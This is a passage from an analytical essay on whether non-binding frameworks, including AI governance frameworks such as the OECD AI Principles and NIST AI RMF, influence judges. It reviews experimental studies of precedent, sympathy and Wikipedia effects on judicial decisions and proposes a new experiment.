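| Nuremberg Code and Declaration of Helsinki | A military tribunal and a private doctors' association | Did the patient consent? | Yes, at least 84 countries required consent | Helsinki often revised, but consent has remained central |
| UN Guiding Principles | A UN expert, with the Human Rights Council's endorsement | Did the company look for harm and address it? | In part | Unrevised since 2011 |
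| Rio Declaration | More than 170 governments | None about how much pollution is too much | Not as a definite limit | Unrevised since 1992 |
| OECD AI Principles | Governments | Did people know they were dealing with AI? | The definition widely, the principles in part | Definition revised in 2023, other text in 2024 |
| AI RMF | One US agency | Did the firm test its system and keep records? | A few US states have referred to it | Under revision |
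| Frontier safety frameworks | The company itself | Did the company do what it promised? | California requires large developers to publish one | Companies revise them often |

Official authorship gives a non-binding instrument less of an advantage than one might expect. The Declaration of Helsinki came from a private association and succeeded where the intergovernmental Rio Declaration failed. Most AI frameworks have origins at least as respectable, so authorship shouldn't be their main obstacle. Frontier safety frameworks are different because the companies that write them are likely to be the defendants. Plaintiffs can quote a company's own promises against it, and Shell's case suggests that they can also quote outside guidance the company has endorsed.

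Judges' reasons for looking at outside texts matter more. Dutch judges have to base the unwritten standard of care on objective sources. The judges in *Abdullahi* had to find a universal norm before the case could proceed, and South African judges interpret the Bill of Rights under section 39. In each instance, judges used other texts to fill a gap in binding law. Colombia's Constitutional Court had no such gap in T-323, so its long survey of AI frameworks did not affect the result. A citation is most likely to influence a ruling where the governing law is an open standard, such as reasonable care, and the judge has to explain how she decided what it requires.

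An instrument's age helps only if the relevant passage stays the same. The World Medical Association has revised the Declaration of Helsinki many times, but a lawyer in 1996 and a lawyer in 2009 could both cite it for the need for consent. The energy agency's figures, by contrast, changed within two years. Among AI frameworks, the OECD's broad values have survived since 2019 with modest changes, while developers have repeatedly rewritten their capability thresholds. The vaguest parts of AI frameworks are therefore the most stable, and a judge who needed a passage precise enough to decide a case would be more likely to find it out of date.

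A Dutch court would probably treat the AI RMF much as the appeal court treated the Guiding Principles. Judges could use it to support a general duty to identify and reduce the risks of an AI system. A claimant who demanded an error rate below 2% would need another source for that figure, such as a technical benchmark, and the figure would meet the same objections as the energy agency's forecast.

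The best candidate for a history like that of medical consent is the modest provision in the OECD Principles that people should know when they are interacting with an AI system. A judge can decide yes or no whether that standard was met, and the answer doesn't depend on how capable the system is. The EU, South Korea and several American states already require some form of disclosure. This is still far from 84 countries, and the details differ. If many more legislatures followed, a judge could cite their laws as evidence of an accepted standard and would hardly need to cite the OECD.

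## Experiments on whether non-binding sources change judges' decisions

A judge can decide a case first and look for sources to cite afterwards. Her ruling might look the same as if the source had influenced her, so a close reading can show only whether her stated reasons needed the source. To find out whether a source changes judges' decisions, researchers have to give it to a randomly chosen group of judges and compare their decisions with those of judges who didn't receive it.

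### One appeal and three precedents

Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020) ran such an experiment with 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. They reported it in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, later published as *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021). Each judge had up to 55 minutes to decide an appeal at the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The defendant, a senior officer, had supplied forces that committed war crimes, and the judges had to decide whether such help is criminal only if it was "specifically directed" at the crimes.

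The judges received both sides' arguments, the agreed facts, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal decision. A computer chose the earlier decision at random from three:

- a decision that spent more than twenty pages rejecting the "specific direction" requirement, which favoured upholding the conviction
- a decision that mentioned the requirement in a short definition, which weakly favoured the defendant
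- a decision that had acquitted a defendant on identical facts because of the requirement

The first two were only persuasive authority, because they involved different facts and arguably did not need to settle the question. The researchers had based their case on a real one, and the third was the tribunal's ruling in that real case, with the names changed. They added it after running the American sessions, so no American judge saw it.

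The computer also assigned each judge either a Croat defendant who regretted the bloodshed and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb nationalist defendant who mocked the tribunal. These traits had no legal bearing on guilt.

Overall, 81% of the judges upheld the conviction. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the factor had no effect.

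| Comparison | Difference in share upholding the conviction | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile precedent against the weakly favourable one | 5 percentage points | 0.19 |
| Hostile precedent against the acquittal on identical facts | 6 percentage points | 0.16 |
| Unsympathetic defendant against the sympathetic one | 9 percentage points | 0.06 |

Roughly four in five judges upheld the conviction even after reading the acquittal. Spamann and colleagues suspect that the gravity of the war crimes swayed them. The published article is subtitled "No Precedent Effects", which is stronger than the data allow. Compared with the acquittal, the hostile precedent could have multiplied the odds of upholding the conviction by anything from 0.7 to 4 (95% confidence interval). If 78% of judges uphold the conviction after reading the acquittal, that range corresponds to between 71% and 93% upholding it after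 reading the hostile precedent. The researchers would have needed about 670 judges for each precedent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 78% and 84%.

The results also varied between countries. Every Indian judge who read the acquittal upheld the conviction, although Indian courts follow precedent as a matter of principle. The Chinese judges, whose legal system has no such general principle, did respond to precedent when the researchers analysed them separately.

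After the verdict, the judges chose a prison sentence. The instructions explained the task with an example of 10, 25 or 40 years, also assigned at random. The median sentence was almost seven years longer among judges who saw 40 years than among those who saw 10. The example therefore had a clearer effect than the precedents did, although it had no legal authority.

### What the judges wrote

The American results came out first, in Spamann and Klöhn (2016), *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but they upheld one defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's. Their written reasons discussed the precedent, the law and policy, and did not mention the defendant's character. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more, and anyone who read only the written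 reasons would probably have made the same mistake.

This is the best evidence that a judge can mention a source in her reasons without being influenced by it, but it comes from only about thirty judges. The larger study doesn't confirm the result independently, because its 299 judges include the same thirty or so, and the gap between the two defendants was much smaller there. Across all seven countries, judges who mentioned the precedent responded to it somewhat more than the rest. Their decisions differed by 11 points between the hostile precedent and the acquittal, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.14).

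In a later experiment with a more ordinary dispute, Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 American federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. The sympathy result is a reason not to conclude from the earlier study that judges generally follow their feelings.

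The car accident experiment also compared a fixed rule with an open standard. The older, fixed rule applied the law of the place where the accident happened. The standard applied the law of the place with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. It came from the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, a text by a private association of lawyers that binds judges only where courts have adopted it. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on a law blog, the researchers report that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to decide as the fixed rule required. If a legislature adopted an AI framework's open-ended wording, judges might similarly keep deciding by the rules they already knew.

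### Wikipedia articles on Irish cases

*User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024) studied real judgments. Law students and lecturers wrote Wikipedia articles on 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions that did not have one. The researchers had paired decisions that came from the same year and area of law and had similar citation records. They posted one randomly chosen article from each pair and kept the other 77 private.

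In this experiment, the researchers tested whether Wikipedia articles, which are non-binding, affected which Supreme Court decisions judges cited. Those decisions bind Ireland's lower courts whether or not Wikipedia covers them.

Across all courts, an article increased citations of a decision by about 23%, but this result was only marginally significant, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.12. *Trial by Internet* (Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, put the increase at 39%. Both analyses found that the effect came from the High Court, where most serious cases start. In the 2024 version, an article added 0.13 High Court citations a month to a previous average of 0.19, a 66% increase. Citations by the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court did not measurably change.

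The High Court increase is relative to the decisions without articles. After the articles went up, High Court citations of the decisions without them fell by about 0.13 a month, partly because of the pandemic, while citations of the decisions with articles stayed roughly level. Most of the articles appeared in May 2020 and the count ended that December, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasted.

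Thompson and colleagues think High Court judges relied on Wikipedia more because they were busier. The High Court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, compared with one for every 26 in the higher courts. Their explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary workload, and the courts differ in other ways.

The researchers also used the private articles to test whether judges borrowed wording from Wikipedia. They compared the vocabulary of each article with that of later judgments citing the same decision, giving less weight to common words. Posting an article increased the resemblance, which would not be expected if judges were using Wikipedia only to find the original decision. The increase remained when the researchers removed quotations from the articles, which suggests that some of the students' own analysis had reached the judgments. The evidence for this is moderate,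 with significance levels from 3.5% to 13.7% depending on the method.

It is less clear whether judges or lawyers were reading the Wikipedia articles. The researchers found more citations that supported the judge's conclusion, but hardly any more negative ones, in which the judge distinguished or rejected the cited case. They argue that lawyers on both sides would have produced more of each kind, so judges or their staff were probably using Wikipedia themselves. But negative citations are rare. The decisions had on average 3.0 supportive citations and 0.42 negative ones, so if the articles had raised both by the same proportion, negative citations would have risen by only about 0.002 a month, compared with the estimated rise of 0.001. The experiment therefore can't rule out that lawyers read the articles and judges took the wording from their briefs.

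### Why the results are compatible

The laboratory studies measured who won, and the Irish study measured which decisions judges cited and in what words. Thompson and colleagues did not test whether the articles changed the result of any case. More than 80% of the extra High Court citations were neutral, so a judge could add many of them without changing her mind, because neutral citations describe the legal background without supporting or opposing her conclusion.

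The studies also tested different things. In the laboratory, every judge received a precedent and arguments about how to read it, so the researchers could learn only whether the precedent's content mattered. In Ireland, the articles made some decisions easier to find and understand. A judge who resists precedents she dislikes may still use a convenient summary of one that supports her.

Together, the experiments suggest that citation counts can overstate or understate how much a source influences judges. The counts include sources that judges discussed but that may not have affected the decision, and they miss sources like the Wikipedia articles, which judges used without naming them as legal authorities.

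### What carries over to AI frameworks

The Irish result probably applies fairly directly to AI frameworks. NIST's AI RMF is free, easy to find online and widely summarized, so a busy trial judge with a case about an AI system might well take her vocabulary from a summary. If she then described reasonable care in terms of governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk, later judges could follow her wording without consulting NIST. Higher courts may also rely on secondhand accounts, since Colombia's Constitutional Court took its account of NIST's principles for explainable AI from an outside submission.

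The sentencing result suggests that frameworks could also influence judges through the numbers they contain. If a framework recommended an error rate below 2%, a judge might set her own figure closer to 2%, even if she considered the framework irrelevant. Most AI frameworks contain few such numbers, which limits this kind of influence.

The weak effect of precedent is harder to apply to AI frameworks. A tribunal's own ruling on identical facts barely changed judges' decisions in that experiment, but those judges knew criminal law well and had strong feelings about war crimes. Few judges know how a hospital should test a chatbot, so a framework might give them information they lack, much as an expert witness would. It could then affect the outcome even though it has less legal standing than a precedent.

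None of these experiments tested regulators or compliance staff. A compliance officer isn't deciding between two parties and may adopt a framework just because customers ask for it, so non-binding sources could affect her decisions much more than a judge's.

### Whether people notice that endorsements are copies

The judicial experiments varied the source but not the number of bodies endorsing it. Psychologists have varied the number and independence of sources in experiments with ordinary people, with conflicting results. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) found that people who read several news articles supporting the same conclusion were about as confident in it when all the articles relied on one original source as when each relied on a different one. *Information Utility and the Multiple Source Effect* (Harkins and Petty, 1987) found that several speakers persuaded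 students more than one speaker did, but not when the students learned that the speakers had worked together as a committee.

People may therefore discount copied endorsements only when someone points out the copying. Judges have more practice at weighing evidence, and opposing lawyers have a reason to raise the issue. But even specialists often have trouble seeing when one AI framework draws on another.

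### A direct test

An experiment could directly test whether endorsements add authority. Judges would decide the earlier example, in which a patient sues a clinic over its chatbot's advice, and a voluntary framework would recommend the realistic testing the clinic had skipped. The framework would have an invented name so judges couldn't rely on what they already thought of NIST. Its text, its issuer and the lawyers' other arguments would be the same for every judge who saw it.

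The researchers would assign each judge at random to one of five groups:

- no framework
- the framework with no endorsements
- the framework with endorsements from two agencies that had each tested its advice
- the framework with endorsements from twelve agencies that had each tested its advice
- the framework with endorsements from the same two agencies and from ten others that had copied them without testing anything

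The file would state plainly which agencies had done their own tests. The share of judges in each group who found the clinic negligent would then help to distinguish four possibilities:

| What moves the judges | Expected pattern of verdicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the framework | All five groups decide alike, even if many judges cite it |
| The framework's content | The four groups with the framework decide alike, and find negligence more often than the group without it |
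| The number of endorsements | Twelve endorsements have the same effect whether or not ten are copies, and more effect than two |
| The independent evidence behind them | Twelve independent endorsements have the most effect, and ten copies add nothing to the first two |

The judges would also write reasons, so that the researchers could compare what they cited with what had influenced their decisions. The researchers would need a pilot to find facts on which judges split about evenly, because any source would have little effect on a case that 81% of them decide the same way.

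Recruiting enough judges would be the main difficulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% between two groups, the researchers would need about 385 judges in each, or more than 1,900 in all. About 450 in all would be enough to detect only differences of 20 points. Law students would be easier to recruit but are a poor substitute. Open Legal Blog Archive (2023) describes a comparison in which 31 federal judges and 91 law students decided the same case. The judges' decisions varied with sympathy and not with the law, and the students' did the opposite.

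To study companies, a field experiment like the Irish one would be more practical. A standards body could pair similar, little-cited technical notes, choose one from each pair at random, and ask several regulators to cite it. If developers then adopted the practices in the chosen notes more often than those in the other notes, the difference would measure how much practical authority the citations added.
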